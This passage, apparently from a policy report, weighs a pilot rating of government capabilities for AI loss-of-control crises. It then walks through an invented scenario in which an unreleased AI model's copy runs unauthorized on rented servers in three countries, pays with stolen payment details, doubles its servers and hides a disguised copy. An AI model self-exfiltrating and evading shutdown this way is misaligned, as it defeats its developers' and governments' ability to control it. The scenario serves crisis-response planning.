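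In the pilot, bringing government institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. But if only decisive measures counted, bringing institutions together passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use passed in 32 percent. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities. If each of those 12 independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is 28 percent (0.9¹²).

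These results support very little. The pilot rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so it covered at most 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario. The research team assigned the ratings itself, with no more than two raters for each, instead of using an outside panel of experts. Coordination may have ranked highly because it is so broad that it helps a little in nearly any crisis. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessments underpowered and the numbers illustrative, and the numbers don't measure what any particular government can do. A government can still use the method to find out which office would act in a given scenario and whether that office has the legal power to do so.

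### Seventy-two hours in three countries

This scenario is invented, and its result depends on the assumed numbers. A developer discovers that a copy of its unreleased AI model is running without authorization on rented servers in countries A, B and C. The copy has 10 servers in each country and uses stolen payment details to double that number every 12 hours. After t hours, it has 10 × 2^(t/12) servers in any country that hasn't stopped it. The copy can't return to a country that has stopped it.

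Under a single command, an international body can give orders to cloud companies in all three countries. The developer calls the body within an hour, a duty officer confirms the evidence by hour 4, and the companies shut everything down by hour 8, when the system has about 16 servers in each country. One team spends the next two days examining the records. But if the duty officer refers the matter to a divided committee and the shutdown comes at hour 48, the system has 160 servers per country. An overly broad order could also disable legitimate services in all three countries at once.

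If the authorities don't coordinate, country A shuts down and erases its servers at hour 12, destroying payment records that would have helped the other countries find the remaining servers. Country B learns of the problem from news reports and acts at hour 36. Country C has no law covering cloud companies, and getting a court order takes until hour 72.

In the last version, the three countries keep separate emergency centers but have agreed on triggers in advance. The developer must notify all three centers at once. When any two confirm the evidence, all three must order their own cloud companies to suspend the suspicious servers for up to 72 hours, without erasing anything. A center may exempt a server that patients depend on if it isolates the server and tells the other centers. Countries A and B finish by hour 8, and C, which has fewer staff, by hour 12. At hour 30, engineers in C find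 a disguised copy that everyone had missed, so the other two countries search again. A court must approve any suspension that continues past hour 72.

The table leaves out the disguised copy and counts the servers running when each country first acts.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single command, prompt | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| Single command, delayed to hour 48 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 480 |
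| Uncoordinated authorities | 20 | 80 | 640 | 740 |
| Many centers with agreed triggers | 16 | 16 | 20 | 52 |

The agreed triggers work nearly as well as a single command that acts promptly, and two of the three centers can start the response even if the third hesitates. Requiring two confirmations also protects against a false alarm at one center. But the agreement would fail if two centers relied on the same faulty software, or if C broke its promise. If C had never joined, the AI system could keep running there and try to rent new servers in A and B.

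Every arrangement in the table could also fail if the system spread too quickly. If it doubled its servers every hour, it would have 2,560 in each country by hour 8. At that speed, cloud companies would have to detect and suspend it automatically under rules governments had already approved, and officials would review the suspension afterward.

In late 2026, a real case would probably look most like the uncoordinated version. If country A were the United States, California's law might give the developer 24 hours to report, or 15 days if nobody judged the danger imminent. The EU's voluntary code would allow five days to report a model that had copied itself out of its developer's control. If country C were China, its officials might be able to act within hours of hearing about the system, but nobody would have a clear duty to tell them.
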